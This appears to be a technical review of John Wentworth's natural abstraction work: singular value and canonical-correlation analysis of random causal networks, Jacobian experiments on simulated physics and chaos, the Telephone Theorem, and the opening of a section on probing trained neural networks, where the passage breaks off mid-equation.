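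An effective rank far below the exact rank is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Few physical objects have a small set of nodes that blocks every route between distant parts. In a wooden chair, for example, no three atoms block every route from the leg to the backrest. Short summaries of most objects therefore have to come from influences fading or merging on the way, which we would expect to make the effective rank much lower than the exact rank.

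### Large covariances can carry little information

Wentworth's post and its comments do not test how much information any small but nonzero singular values represent. A small example shows that their relative size can be a very misleading measure of this.

Take two independent pairs of variables, $(X_1, Y_1)$ and $(X_2, Y_2)$, and let the correlation within each pair be 0.9. Both variables in the first pair have a standard deviation of 1,000, and both in the second have a standard deviation of 0.01. The cross-covariance matrix is

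$$\mathrm{Cov}[X,Y] = \begin{pmatrix} 9\times10^{5} & 0\\ 0 & 9\times10^{-5}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's singular values differ by a factor of $10^{10}$. With Wentworth's stricter cutoff, $10^{-8}$ of the largest value, it has rank 1. Yet each pair carries about 1.2 bits, so the cutoff discards half the information.

A large singular value can also come with very little shared information. If two variables with standard deviations of 1,000 have a correlation of 0.01, their covariance is 10,000. Two variables with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 have a covariance of 0.99. The first pair's singular value is larger by a factor of about 10,000, but its variables share less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information, compared with 2.8 bits for the second pair.

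The first $k$ pieces of an SVD give the closest approximation under the two common measures of error that *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* discusses, which are the largest singular value of the remainder and the square root of the sum of the remainder's squared singular values. This doesn't help here, because both measures are in units of covariance. They favor approximations that are accurate for the variables that vary a lot, whether or not those variables are informative. Canonical correlations avoid this problem, and *Introduction*, the opening post of a 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, uses them as its key technique.

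In at least one neighbourhood, Wentworth's variables do not all have similar scales, even though they all came from one formula with one noise variance. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The largest singular value printed for neighbourhoods 1 and 3 is $7.5\times10^{11}$, so at least one of the two combinations of variables whose covariance it measures must have a standard deviation of about 870,000 or more. If the noise at each node had a standard deviation of 1, the scales in that neighbourhood differ by a factor of nearly a million.

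### What the noise guarantees

The scale objection has a good reply, though Wentworth did not make it. The second pair in the example could carry 1.2 bits with tiny covariances only because its variables hardly varied. In Wentworth's network every node has its own noise, so no combination of variables can vary so little.

Let $\lambda_{\min}(X)$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{XX}$. This is the lowest variance that any weighted combination of $X$ can have if the squares of its weights add up to 1. The rescaling that turns singular values into canonical correlations can increase a singular value by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(X)}$ on one side and $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(Y)}$ on the other, so

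$$\rho_k \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(X)\,\lambda_{\min}(Y)}}.$$

A singular value that is small enough in absolute terms therefore guarantees a small canonical correlation. Small enough here means small compared with the variation in the combinations of variables that vary least in the two neighbourhoods, regardless of the largest singular value.

It is tempting to put the quietest variance at $s^2$, the noise variance of a single node, but it can be lower. Suppose that a parent has variance 1 and its child is twice the parent plus noise of variance 1. The child's variance is 5, but the quietest combination of the two has a variance of only about 0.17, because much of the parent's variation cancels against the child's. For a whole network, the formula for the covariance matrix gives

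$$\lambda_{\min} \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{\lVert I-W\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert I-W\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $I-W$. Looking at only one neighbourhood cannot lower this floor. Each row and column of $I-W$ contains a 1 and, on average, about three weights with a typical size of 0.8, so 10 is a cautious guess for $\lVert I-W\rVert$. The floor is then $s^2/100$, and no canonical correlation can exceed $100\,\sigma_k/s^2$.

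The table applies this to the printed singular values, assuming $s^2 = 1$. A dash means the ceiling is above 1 and so rules nothing out.

| Position in the list | Highest possible correlation, neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Highest possible correlation, neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.10 | – |
| 5 | 0.020 | – |
| 6 | 0.0011 | – |
| 7 | 0.0005 | – |
| 8 | $5\times10^{-8}$ | – |
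| 9 | $3\times10^{-8}$ | 0.059 |
| 10 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 0.035 |

For neighbourhoods 1 and 2, the fourth and later values add up to less than a hundredth of a bit, so a three-variable summary is enough for practical purposes. Wentworth's count of three therefore holds even if the fourth to seventh values are genuine.

For neighbourhoods 1 and 3, the argument rules out only the ninth singular value and those after it. The values drop steeply after the third, but the fourth is still 2,240, and a combination with that much covariance could carry several bits or almost none. The drop therefore doesn't show that only three variables matter. We can safely conclude that at most eight do, which is still few for a neighbourhood of 109.

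These ceilings depend on the noise variance and the numerical accuracy of the computation, and the post does not settle either. If the noise variance was 0.01 instead of 1, every ceiling would be a hundred times higher, and the fourth and fifth values between neighbourhoods 1 and 2 could matter. If the computation lost half of its digits, as Wentworth feared, the true fourth value between those neighbourhoods could be as large as 0.006, and its ceiling would rise to 0.6.

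The bound can show that a small singular value carries little information, but not that a large one carries much. Even the leading combinations could be weakly correlated if they include a lot of unrelated variation, and the printed numbers don't rule this out. Computing the canonical correlations would settle the question, and would require only two more blocks of the covariance matrix, one for each neighbourhood. The calculation needs some care, because inverting a matrix whose variances differ by a factor of $10^{11}$ or more leaves few reliable digits in double precision.

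### The drop that random multiplication produces by itself

A measurement is easier to interpret alongside what one would have seen anyway. The natural baseline here is a product of random matrices.

Imagine cutting a network into successive slices, with all the arrows running from each slice to the next. If $z_t$ holds the variables in slice $t$, then $z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $A_t$ contains the weights and $\varepsilon_t$ the new noise. The noise that enters after the first slice is independent of that slice, so it drops out of the covariance:

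$$\mathrm{Cov}[z_0, z_n] = \Sigma_0\,(A_n A_{n-1}\cdots A_1)^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance matrix of the first slice. Wentworth's triangulation is messier, but its covariances between distant parts also come from repeated multiplication by random weights.

Mathematicians have studied such products since the middle of the twentieth century. Furstenberg and Kesten proved in 1960 that, under mild conditions, the largest singular value of a long product of random matrices grows or shrinks at a definite exponential rate. Oseledets extended this in 1968 to the whole list. The $k$-th singular value behaves like $e^{\mu_k n}$ after $n$ multiplications, and the rates $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the Lyapunov exponents of the product. (The same exponents measure how fast nearby trajectories separate in a chaotic system. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*,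 Wentworth hoped to calculate something like them locally and to work out from them what information survives.)

The exponents usually differ, so the singular values spread apart exponentially. This happens even with random matrices that nobody designed to abstract anything. For two-by-two matrices with independent standard normal entries, the gap between the two exponents is exactly $\ln 2$, so in the long run each multiplication halves the second singular value relative to the first, on average. After thirty multiplications, the first is typically about a billion times larger than the second.

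Singular values can also drop fast without any loss of information. Without noise in the two-by-two case, the final two numbers still determine the starting two exactly, because a random matrix almost certainly has an inverse. Both canonical correlations are then 1, however far apart the singular values are.

With noise at every step, what matters is whether an influence grows or shrinks. Consider three independent chains that start with variance 1. Each step multiplies the first chain by 2, the second by 1.5 and the third by 0.5, and adds noise of variance 1 to each. After 80 steps, the covariance between the start and the end of the second chain is only $10^{-10}$ of that for the first. But the growing chains amplify their early noise along with the signal, so their correlations level off instead of vanishing. For a growth factor $a$ greater than 1, the squared correlation approaches

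$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

The first chain retains exactly 1 bit about its starting point and the second about 0.58 bits. The third retains essentially nothing, because its signal shrinks while new noise keeps coming in. A summary therefore needs two variables, but a relative cutoff of $10^{-8}$ would find only one. The same reasoning applies to random slices, where the number of combinations whose correlation persists at any distance equals the number of positive Lyapunov exponents, regardless of the gaps between those exponents.

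Random multiplication produces a fast drop in singular values almost automatically. This helps the claim of abstractability, which is about most physical systems, because a mechanism that needs only many steps, unequal growth and noise is a good candidate for something that happens in most of them. But it also means that Wentworth's spectrum was not a demanding test. Someone who knew the theorems would have expected the singular values to fall steeply in almost any long network with random weights, whether or not the hypothesis was true of chairs and trees.

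Because the result is generic, it is limited in what it can show about human concepts. The theorems give the number of directions that stand out, but the directions themselves depend on the weights and change with each draw of them. A concept such as "the angle of the gear" corresponds to a particular direction, so knowing that a few directions dominate does not identify it.

The drop is common but not inevitable. If every slice only rotated the one before it, all the singular values of the product would equal 1. With a starting variance of 1 and noise of variance 1 at each step, every correlation would fall to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, so no small set of combinations would stand out. Light in clear air is a bit like this, since a camera can record a million separate pixels of a hillside several kilometres away. Distance alone therefore doesn't reduce the hillside to a few numbers. Tests with random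 weights leave out such cases, and a fair test of "most physical systems" would have to include them.

### Whether a shared direction means shared information

Wentworth's other main result was a match of about 0.996 between the two leading directions in neighbourhood 1, as measured from neighbourhoods 2 and 3. The random-matrix baseline does not obviously predict this match, so it could be stronger evidence than the short list of singular values, but it may partly result from unequal variances inside neighbourhood 1.

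Suppose that neighbourhood 1 contains only two independent variables, $X_1$ with a standard deviation of 1,000 and $X_2$ with a standard deviation of 1. Two distant observers measure

$$Y = 0.001X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y' = 0.001X_1 - X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated with variances $10^6$ and $1$, they contribute equally to the variance of $0.001X_1 + X_2$ and of $0.001X_1 - X_2$. These two measurements are uncorrelated, so an observer of one needs a different summary from an observer of the other. But their covariances with $(X_1, X_2)$ are $(1000, 1)$ and $(1000, -1)$, so the singular vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.999998 between them. Multiplying each vector by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$ recovers the correct weights, which are proportional to $(0.001, 1)$ and $(0.001, -1)$ and point in nearly opposite directions.

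Something like this may have happened in the 2021 run, depending on how unequal the variances inside neighbourhood 1 were. The singular values do not show how unequal they were, because the very large scales could all have been in neighbourhood 3. The PCA comparison that a commenter proposed in 2021 would have helped to find out.

If PCA on neighbourhood 1 had found the same two directions, Wentworth would not have regarded the match as an artefact. He thought that in large neighbourhoods, high variance and relevance at a distance both come from an influence that has spread to many variables. He also suggested running PCA on neighbourhood 1 together with many distant neighbourhoods. The variables that carry neighbourhood 1's summary would all covary, so the summary should appear among the leading components.

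The commenter accepted much of this but suggested that PCA might work better on natural systems than on designed ones, because designers often keep noise low and remove redundancy. An SVD between distant neighbourhoods, the commenter thought, might work equally well on both. This is a sensible worry about using PCA as a shortcut. For example, a single bit in a computer's memory can change everything the machine does later while contributing almost nothing to the total variance.

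One of Wentworth's results is weak evidence against the idea that high variance explains everything. In the Erdős–Rényi graphs, where nothing is far away, the directions matched only some of the time. If a few high-variance directions were enough to make any two observers agree, the directions should have matched consistently in these graphs too, unless the variances there were more even. He published no variances for either kind of graph, so we can't check whether they were.

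A control would be more convincing. It would keep the covariance matrix of neighbourhood 1, replace the two distant neighbourhoods with invented ones that depend on neighbourhood 1 through random coefficients, and compare the singular vectors again. If the singular vectors for the invented neighbourhoods also agreed at 0.996, the original figure would not be evidence of shared summaries. If they agreed much less, the difference would have to come from the network itself. A still better test would compare the summary variables themselves, by combining the variables in neighbourhood 1 with the weights $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}u_i$ and measuring the correlation between the resulting combinations.

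### Is the border between the regimes the hardest case?

Wentworth's argument for generality also relied on his choice of weights. He assumed that the border between weak and strong weights was the hardest case, so success there would imply success everywhere.

He was right that weak weights leave nothing to summarise. But he confused variance with information when he argued that strong weights make one giant principal component dominate. In the three-chain example, the first chain had nearly all of the covariance, but the second still carried more than half a bit of information.

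With more variables, the difference can be very large. Suppose that each slice has 100 variables, that each variable depends on all 100 in the slice before, and that the weights are independent and normal with mean zero and variance $v$. A standard result for Gaussian matrices gives the Lyapunov exponents, to a good approximation for all but the last few:

$$\mu_k \approx \tfrac12 \ln\big(v\,(100-k)\big)$$

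The border lies at about $v = 0.01$, where even the largest exponent is slightly negative and no influence grows. Doubling the variance to 0.02 makes about the first 49 exponents positive. About half of the slice's dimensions then keep some correlation with the starting slice at any distance, although the weakest of these correlations are small. After 200 steps, a relative cutoff of $10^{-8}$ would count only about 17 of these dimensions. In this network, the border is one of the easiest places to find a short summary, and the summary is much longer in the strong regime.

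Wentworth's network could give different numbers from this one because its arrows connect only neighbours and he compared patches of about 110 nodes instead of whole slices. Other parts of the sheet would therefore interfere with the signal between patches. His claim could still hold for such patches, but it doesn't follow from his argument.

The two pairs he printed offer a small clue. The largest singular value between neighbourhoods 1 and 3 is more than a million times the one between neighbourhoods 1 and 2, which suggests much stronger growth along the way. The noise also allows up to eight variables between neighbourhoods 1 and 3, compared with three between 1 and 2. If short summaries depend on influences not growing too much, the number of variables should increase with growth, as these limits do. But two pairs are far too few to establish a trend, and these are upper limits on the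 information rather than measurements of it. A run at several weight variances that reported canonical correlations would show whether the number does increase.

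## Simulated physics and the obstacle of chaos, 2021

The random network contained no objects that a person would recognise, so it could not test human-compatibility. The April plan was to test that with simulations of something realistic. When readers of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* offered to help with the modelling, Wentworth suggested an experiment in the comments. One reader built a small version of it and described the attempt in a few short comments, with some pictures and very few numbers.

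### Finding objects from derivatives

Engineers calculate how a bridge bends or a car body crumples using finite-element models, which divide an object into many small pieces and compute the forces between neighbouring pieces. Wentworth proposed running such a model forward in time, differentiating the final positions and momenta of all the pieces with respect to the initial ones, and taking the SVD of the resulting Jacobian. The "distance" in this experiment is time instead of space. If the starting state has small independent errors, a low-rank Jacobian means a low-rank covariance between start and end.

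He expected the Jacobian to have approximately low rank, which would support abstractability. He also expected the singular vectors to match objects, with each vector's nonzero entries corresponding to the positions and momenta of a single object's pieces. This second prediction tests human-compatibility, because anyone can look at the pieces with nonzero entries and see whether they form an object.

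Wentworth ruled out chaotic systems. He also advised against purely rigid bodies, for which the method would obviously work. He suggested cloth, jelly or a sticky hand (a stretchy toy), with several recognisable parts and enough local damping to prevent small-scale chaos. He also suggested damped waves. He thought fluids might work if the flow was not turbulent and the variables described fixed points in space instead of drifting parcels of fluid.

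The smallest possible example shows how the method should work, and also a weakness in the second prediction. Two particles on a line share a strongly damped spring. Wherever they start, they settle at a fixed distance from each other around their average starting position, so the Jacobian approaches

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 1 and 0. The first singular vector weights both particles equally, which gives the position of the pair as a whole. The initial stretch of the spring has no lasting effect.

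With a second pair some distance away, the singular values become 1, 1, 0 and 0, which correctly gives two summary variables. But when two singular values are equal, the SVD can return any two perpendicular directions in the plane their singular vectors span. It could return $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, which each mark one object, or $(1,1,1,1)/2$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, which each mark all four particles. A group of three and a group of two would also tie, because each damped group contributes a singular value of exactly 1, whatever its size. The singular vectors can therefore fail to match the objects even in a system with perfect short summaries. One remedy would be to search the combinations of leading vectors for those with the fewest nonzero entries.

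The prediction can also hold trivially, so testing it is only informative for objects that affect each other. If two objects never touch, the Jacobian entries relating them are zero, and each singular vector stays within one object as long as the two objects' singular values differ.

### Working without the full Jacobian

A model with 100,000 pieces, each with three position and three momentum coordinates, has 600,000 variables. Its Jacobian would have 360 billion entries and take up nearly three terabytes. Wentworth therefore advised against computing it explicitly.

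Instead, he suggested writing a function that takes a fixed vector $u$ and returns

$$\nabla_{x_0}\,(x_t\cdot u) = J^{\mathsf T}u.$$

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so backpropagation can find its gradient in one backward pass through the simulation. (Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, applies the chain rule from the end of a calculation to the beginning.) The gradient has only as many entries as the starting state. Standard software can then treat this function like a matrix and find its largest singular values and their vectors.

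The simplest such procedure starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $J^{\mathsf T}Jv$, rescaled to length 1. Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the $i$-th singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, so the strongest direction soon dominates. More refined versions find several directions at once. All these procedures also need the forward product $Jv$, the response of the final state to a small nudge along $v$, which takes about as much computation as another run of the simulation. If only a few singular values matter, a modest number of runs is enough, and there is no need to store the three terabytes.

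### The reader's simulation

Wentworth had recommended Houdini, a professional animation package, for striking visuals. The reader found it too demanding for their laptop and instead wrote a simple particle simulation with pygame, a Python library for making games. The first version had five particles, three joined by springs in one group and two in another, and ran for 200 steps. In two dimensions, five particles have 20 position and velocity coordinates, so the Jacobian would be a 20-by-20 table.

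The program calculated the Jacobian from each frame to the next. By the chain rule, the product of these matrices is the Jacobian of the whole run:

$$J = J_{200}\,J_{199}\cdots J_1$$

Even this small run took a couple of minutes. The reader then used a tool that compiles symbolic formulas and could quickly simulate hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. At that size, the full Jacobian fit easily in memory, and the SVD was not yet the slow part.

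Wentworth had told readers to watch for entries as large as $10^{30}$ or $10^{200}$, which would probably mean that the system was chaotic. Small differences that grow by about 7% per step increase by a factor of $10^{30}$ in 1,000 steps, so entries this large don't require violent motion.

The entries did explode in the larger simulation. The reader had expected them to shrink towards zero, if anything, because the configuration looked very stable. The best objects they had managed to make were wheels that bounced off each other. They planned to check the program's logic again, but also suspected "quasi-chaotic" behaviour, in which the leftover motion of individual particles depends extremely sensitively on the starting state while the large-scale state remains stable and predictable.

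Wentworth pointed out that bouncing wheels could be chaotic, like billiard balls. When round objects collide, a small difference in direction becomes a larger one. For equal balls that travel ten diameters between collisions, each collision magnifies the difference roughly tenfold. But the simulation's large-scale motion was so heavily damped that he thought microscopic chaos was more likely. He shared the reader's intuition that the system shouldn't be chaotic.

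To tell a programming error from real sensitivity, they could have moved one particle very slightly, rerun the simulation, and compared the two runs after 50, 100 and 150 steps. If the gap grew as the Jacobian predicted, the derivatives were correct. The thread includes no such check. Whatever the cause, entries of that size make the linear approximation useless, because an entry of $10^{30}$ would turn a starting error the width of an atom into an error of some 10,000 light years in a particle's position.

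The reader intended to write a fuller post, but the thread doesn't link to one and ends with Wentworth's reply about chaos. Nobody in the thread reports whether the singular vectors matched the groups or the wheels, so the attempt is not evidence for or against human-compatibility.

Wentworth proposed a follow-up that would have tested convergence by adding sensors and actuators to the simulation, training a controller to use them, and checking whether the controller's internal data structures corresponded to singular vectors of the Jacobian. He suggested comparing several controller designs and training methods.

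### When a linear approximation holds

*Computing Natural Abstractions* had already stated that the linear method needs smooth dynamics and small noise that stays small because the system is not chaotic. A simulation can violate each of these conditions separately.

Hard collisions make the dynamics non-smooth. If one ball passes another with a millimetre to spare, the Jacobian describes only nudges too small to cause a collision, so it doesn't capture the effect of a two-millimetre nudge toward the other ball. Exactly at the border between a hit and a miss, the derivative may not exist.

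The second condition depends on both the Jacobian and the size of the starting error. If the error is typically of size $s$, the final state is uncertain by up to about $s\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. The approximation is reliable only while that uncertainty is small compared with the distance over which the system's response changes. In a damped structure such as a bridge, $\sigma_1$ may stay modest indefinitely. In a chaotic system it grows exponentially, so a tiny $s$ delays the approximation's failure but doesn't prevent it.

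Even where all the conditions hold, a low rank at one starting state doesn't guarantee a short summary for the others. Consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1^2,\;x_2^2), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 2x_1 & 0\\ 0 & 2x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the point $(1,0)$ the singular values are 2 and 0, so $x_1$ alone seems to be enough. At $(1,1)$ both are 2, so the rank is 2. No smooth one-number summary can work for the whole function, because it would force the rank to be at most 1 everywhere.

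The error can be large even near $(1,0)$. If $x_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, then $x_2^2$ has mean 0.25 and standard deviation about 0.35, and the Jacobian at $(1,0)$ captures none of that variation. Replacing derivatives with covariances from many simulated runs wouldn't help, because positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel, making its covariance with $x_2^2$ zero.

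A better check is to calculate the Jacobian at many starting states and average $J^{\mathsf T}J$ over them. The rank of the average is the number of weighted combinations of the inputs that matter anywhere in the sample. In this example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the average is

$$E\big[J^{\mathsf T}J\big] = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

and both inputs count equally. Engineers use this technique, the active subspace method, to simplify expensive simulations. It would have been a cheap addition to the finite-element proposal, though it does not solve the problem of chaos.

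### Wentworth's argument that chaos is nonlocal

The linear method worked only on systems without chaos, but the April plan had presented chaos as one of the main reasons to expect short summaries, using the box of bouncing balls as its example. The method therefore could not test the hypothesis on the systems where physics gave it some of its clearest support.

According to the September update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth had expected to extend the linear method to some chaotic systems by approximating them locally, and then to apply what he learned from experiments to more complex systems. He ran into a "brick wall" sooner than expected.

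His argument starts from the fact that a chaotic system eventually returns arbitrarily close to an earlier state without ever repeating it exactly. He pictured the trajectory as a large loop that leaves a small box and later comes back. A linear approximation describes the motion inside the box, but the behaviour that brings the trajectory back occurs outside it. The motion inside the box therefore doesn't show whether the system is chaotic or which information the chaos will wipe out, and he concluded that "the whole linear approximation approach is a nonstarter."

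He called this a "hand-wavy intuition", and the update contains no calculation or failed simulation to support it. The argument has two gaps. First, a system can keep returning close to earlier states without being chaotic. Two clock hands whose periods have an irrational ratio do this without ever repeating an arrangement exactly, yet anyone who measures their starting angles can predict them for a very long time. Chaos also requires nearby trajectories to separate, and Jacobians do detect separation. Second, the Jacobian in the finite-element proposal covers more than one small box, because it is the product of the derivatives along the entire trajectory.

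### A chaotic map with the same Jacobian everywhere

A standard example from chaos theory closes both gaps. Arnold's cat map, named after the mathematician Vladimir Arnold and his drawing of a distorted cat, moves a point around a unit square:

$$(x,\,y)\;\mapsto\;(2x+y,\;x+y) \pmod 1$$

"Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part of each coordinate. A point that leaves through the right edge comes back through the left, and one that leaves through the top comes back through the bottom, so the square forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding a third variable, $E$, that never changes gives the system something worth summarising.

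The Jacobian of one step is the same at every point, and after 20 steps it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}^{20} = \begin{pmatrix} 165{,}580{,}141 & 102{,}334{,}155 & 0\\ 102{,}334{,}155 & 63{,}245{,}986 & 0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an observer measures all three starting values with an error of about $10^{-6}$ and wants to forecast the state after 20 steps to two decimal places.

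| Combination of starting values | Singular value | Size of a $10^{-6}$ error after 20 steps | Useful for the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.85x + 0.53y$ | $2.3\times10^{8}$ | 230 | No |
| $E$ | 1 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| $0.53x - 0.85y$ | $4\times10^{-9}$ | $4\times10^{-15}$ | No |

The error of 230 in the first row can't be a literal distance on a square of width 1. The range of possible positions has stretched into a line about 230 units long, which winds around the torus with neighbouring strands only about 0.004 apart. At two decimal places, every position is about equally likely, so the forecast for $x$ and $y$ is no better than a guess. The combination in the last row has too little effect on the final state to matter, so only $E$ is still predictable.

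Yet the SVD ranks the scrambled combination first and $E$ second, with a singular value only about $4\times10^{-9}$ times as large. The cutoff of $10^{-8}$ that Wentworth used for the random network would therefore discard $E$ and leave the scrambled combination, which is the wrong variable, as the only one in the summary.

The linear approximation works for a while. After ten steps, the same starting error has grown only to about 0.015, so $x$ and $y$ are still fairly predictable. The error reaches the width of the square after about 14 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only about seven steps.

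Comparing the torus with a flat plane confirms Wentworth's main point. Without "mod 1", the same rule lets $x$ and $y$ grow without limit. If small random disturbances affect both variables at every step, the leading combination then behaves like the growing chains in the random-network calculation, where the signal and the early noise grow together. When the starting uncertainty is as large as each disturbance, the leading combination retains $\log_2 2.618$, or about 1.4 bits, of information about its starting value, however long the system runs. On the torus, disturbances of size $10^{-6}$ spread the point's possible positions evenly over the surface within 40 steps. After that, even perfect knowledge of the starting $x$ and $y$ is almost useless for predicting its position.

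The plane and the torus have identical Jacobians at every point and step, but different information survives in each, so no calculation that uses only the Jacobians can correctly determine what survives in both.

### What growth rates can still show

After the "nonstarter" remark, Wentworth added that local analysis can still show how quickly trajectories diverge within a region. The average rates over a long run are the Lyapunov exponents, which in the example are 0.96, 0 and −0.96 per step.

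These rates are more useful when the system is known to be confined to a limited space. A combination with a positive rate will then eventually become unpredictable, because it cannot keep growing in a space of fixed size. The largest singular values in a confined system therefore mark the information that chaos destroys first. Wentworth had interpreted the random network's spectrum in the opposite way, taking the largest singular values as the summary.

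Conserved quantities leave a different trace. If $E$ has the same value at the start and at the end of a run, then $E(f(x_0)) = E(x_0)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$J^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla E(x_t) = \nabla E(x_0).$$

If $E$ is a smooth conserved quantity, the Jacobian carries its gradient at the end back to its gradient at the start without exponential growth or decay, however chaotic the system is. The conserved quantity should therefore appear as a growth rate of zero, somewhere in the middle of the spectrum.

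However, a rate of zero is only a hint. Suppose the cat map also has a dial that turns by $\cos(2\pi x)$ of a full circle at each step. Moving the dial's starting position moves its final position by the same amount, so the rate is zero. But $x$ soon becomes unpredictable, and so does the dial's total turn. After 40 steps, the dial's starting position doesn't help predict where it points.

Finding the middle of the spectrum is also numerically difficult. Double-precision rounding errors are about $10^{-16}$ of the largest entry, so once the largest entries exceed about $10^{16}$, rounding errors can obscure a singular value of 1. In the reader's exploding simulation, a plain SVD of the final Jacobian would probably have missed any conserved quantity. Programs that calculate Lyapunov exponents avoid this problem by making the directions they track perpendicular again and rescaling them every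 few steps.

"Nonstarter" is a fair description of using the largest singular values to summarize a chaotic system, but it is too harsh for Jacobians in general. *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, for example, again takes the SVD of a Jacobian, for two clusters of about 1,000 points each.

### The Telephone Theorem

With no linear structure to build on, Wentworth gave up on fast experiments and went back to theory. He tried to generalise the mathematics that physicists use for chaotic systems, starting with conserved quantities. The main result was *The Telephone Theorem*, which he posted on 31 August 2021 and named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

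The theorem concerns a sequence of nested boundaries around some part of a system, such as successive layers of air around a hot toaster. Let $M_0$ be the original state and $M_n$ the state of the $n$-th layer. Each layer affects the next, and $M_0$ can influence distant layers only through the ones in between. Information about $M_0$ can therefore never increase along the way:

$$I(M_0;M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0;M_n)$$

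Mutual information can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. Far enough out, each layer passes on almost all the information about $M_0$ that reaches it.

Wentworth then asked what perfect transmission requires. If $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ contain exactly the same information about $M_0$, then an observer of either must reach the same conclusions about it. Let $f_n(M_n)$ stand for the conclusions from layer $n$, that is, for the distribution of $M_0$ given $M_n$. The two layers must then satisfy

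$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$$

with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. In the cat map with random disturbances, the layers are the states at successive times, and $E$ satisfies the constraint while $x$ and $y$ do not. In a sealed box of gas, the energy and the other quantities that survive the chaos satisfy it too.

He had found this condition two and a half months earlier but abandoned it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic systems, and he wanted results for systems with randomness. He returned to it when he realised that mutual information has to level off in random systems too. Looking for constraints was also more practical, because it meant solving equations instead of calculating the enormous integrals that had blocked the brute-force approach.

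The constraints need to become exact only in the limit. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each new piece, and so on. No single piece preserves the original length, but the average over a generation changes less and less. If each cut has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average after $n$ generations is

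$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{2^n}\right) = \sigma^2\left(1-2^{-n}\right),$$

so the average never becomes less accurate than a single copy of the original. With only one copy per generation, the variance would be $n\sigma^2$ and the information would slowly disappear.

Wentworth suspected that constraints of this kind always involve an average over many independent errors. The growing chains from the random-network calculation are a counterexample. If each step multiplies a variable by 2 and adds fresh noise, the variable divided by $2^n$ converges as $n$ increases, without averaging over copies. Physical quantities can't keep doubling forever, though, so his guess may still hold for the systems he cared about.

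A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics close to a tautology. The commenter took it to show only that the distribution of $M_0$ given $M_n$ is all one needs to keep about $M_n$, and that a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking noticeably forever. The commenter thought that Wentworth really wanted to replace those distributions with quantities such as temperature or pressure, and had no idea how to find them in a general system. The commenter also noted that the proof covers exact conservation, while real systems may approach it only slowly. These are fair criticisms of the theorem as a method of measurement. But the theorem does explain why a summary should include the cat map's $E$ and not its fastest-growing combination, which is the opposite of what the SVD indicated.

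Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that the Telephone Theorem had been his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction for about a year and a half. But the theorem does not limit how many quantities survive. In a system of a thousand frictionless clock hands, every starting angle remains recoverable, so the summary is as long as the full description. The theorem also describes only the limit of long distances, whereas the singular values in the random network were meant to count what gets across a finite distance.

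## Singular values in trained networks, from 2022 on

Chaos is less of an obstacle inside a trained neural network than in a simulation of colliding wheels. The network's calculation has a fixed number of steps, software can differentiate it exactly, and a network whose derivatives exploded would be very hard to train. Wentworth suggested in 2021 that his method might become a tool for looking inside such networks, and in 2022 he tried two experiments with that aim, which he described in a few comments on one of his posts. Other people have since measured singular values in much larger networks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

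### A digit classifier and a few awkward images

*The Pragmascope Idea* (2022) renamed the "abstraction thermometer" of the 2021 plan. A pragmascope (from the Greek for "thing") would take in a trained network, perhaps along with the data or environment it learned from, and output the natural summaries it contains. Wentworth hoped it would show that networks with different architectures but the same training data end up with subsets of the same summaries. He thought the core theory was about 80% finished, but he didn't know what format the output should have, so he proposed to put off that choice and first translate what one network had learned directly into changes in another.

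The proposed experiment starts with two networks of different architectures, trained on the same data to zero loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Many settings of a large network's parameters give zero loss, so small changes in some directions leave the loss at zero, while changes in others raise it steeply. The steepest directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For each steep direction in the first network, the experimenter finds the small change to the training data that would push the parameters that way, then calculates how the same change would move the second network's parameters. Wentworth predicted that they would move along one of the second network's steep directions.

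To calculate these movements, let $f_n$ be a network's output for image $x_n$, let $J_n$ be the derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters $\theta$, and let $L_n''$ be the curvature of the loss as the output changes. At zero loss, small changes in the images and the parameters satisfy

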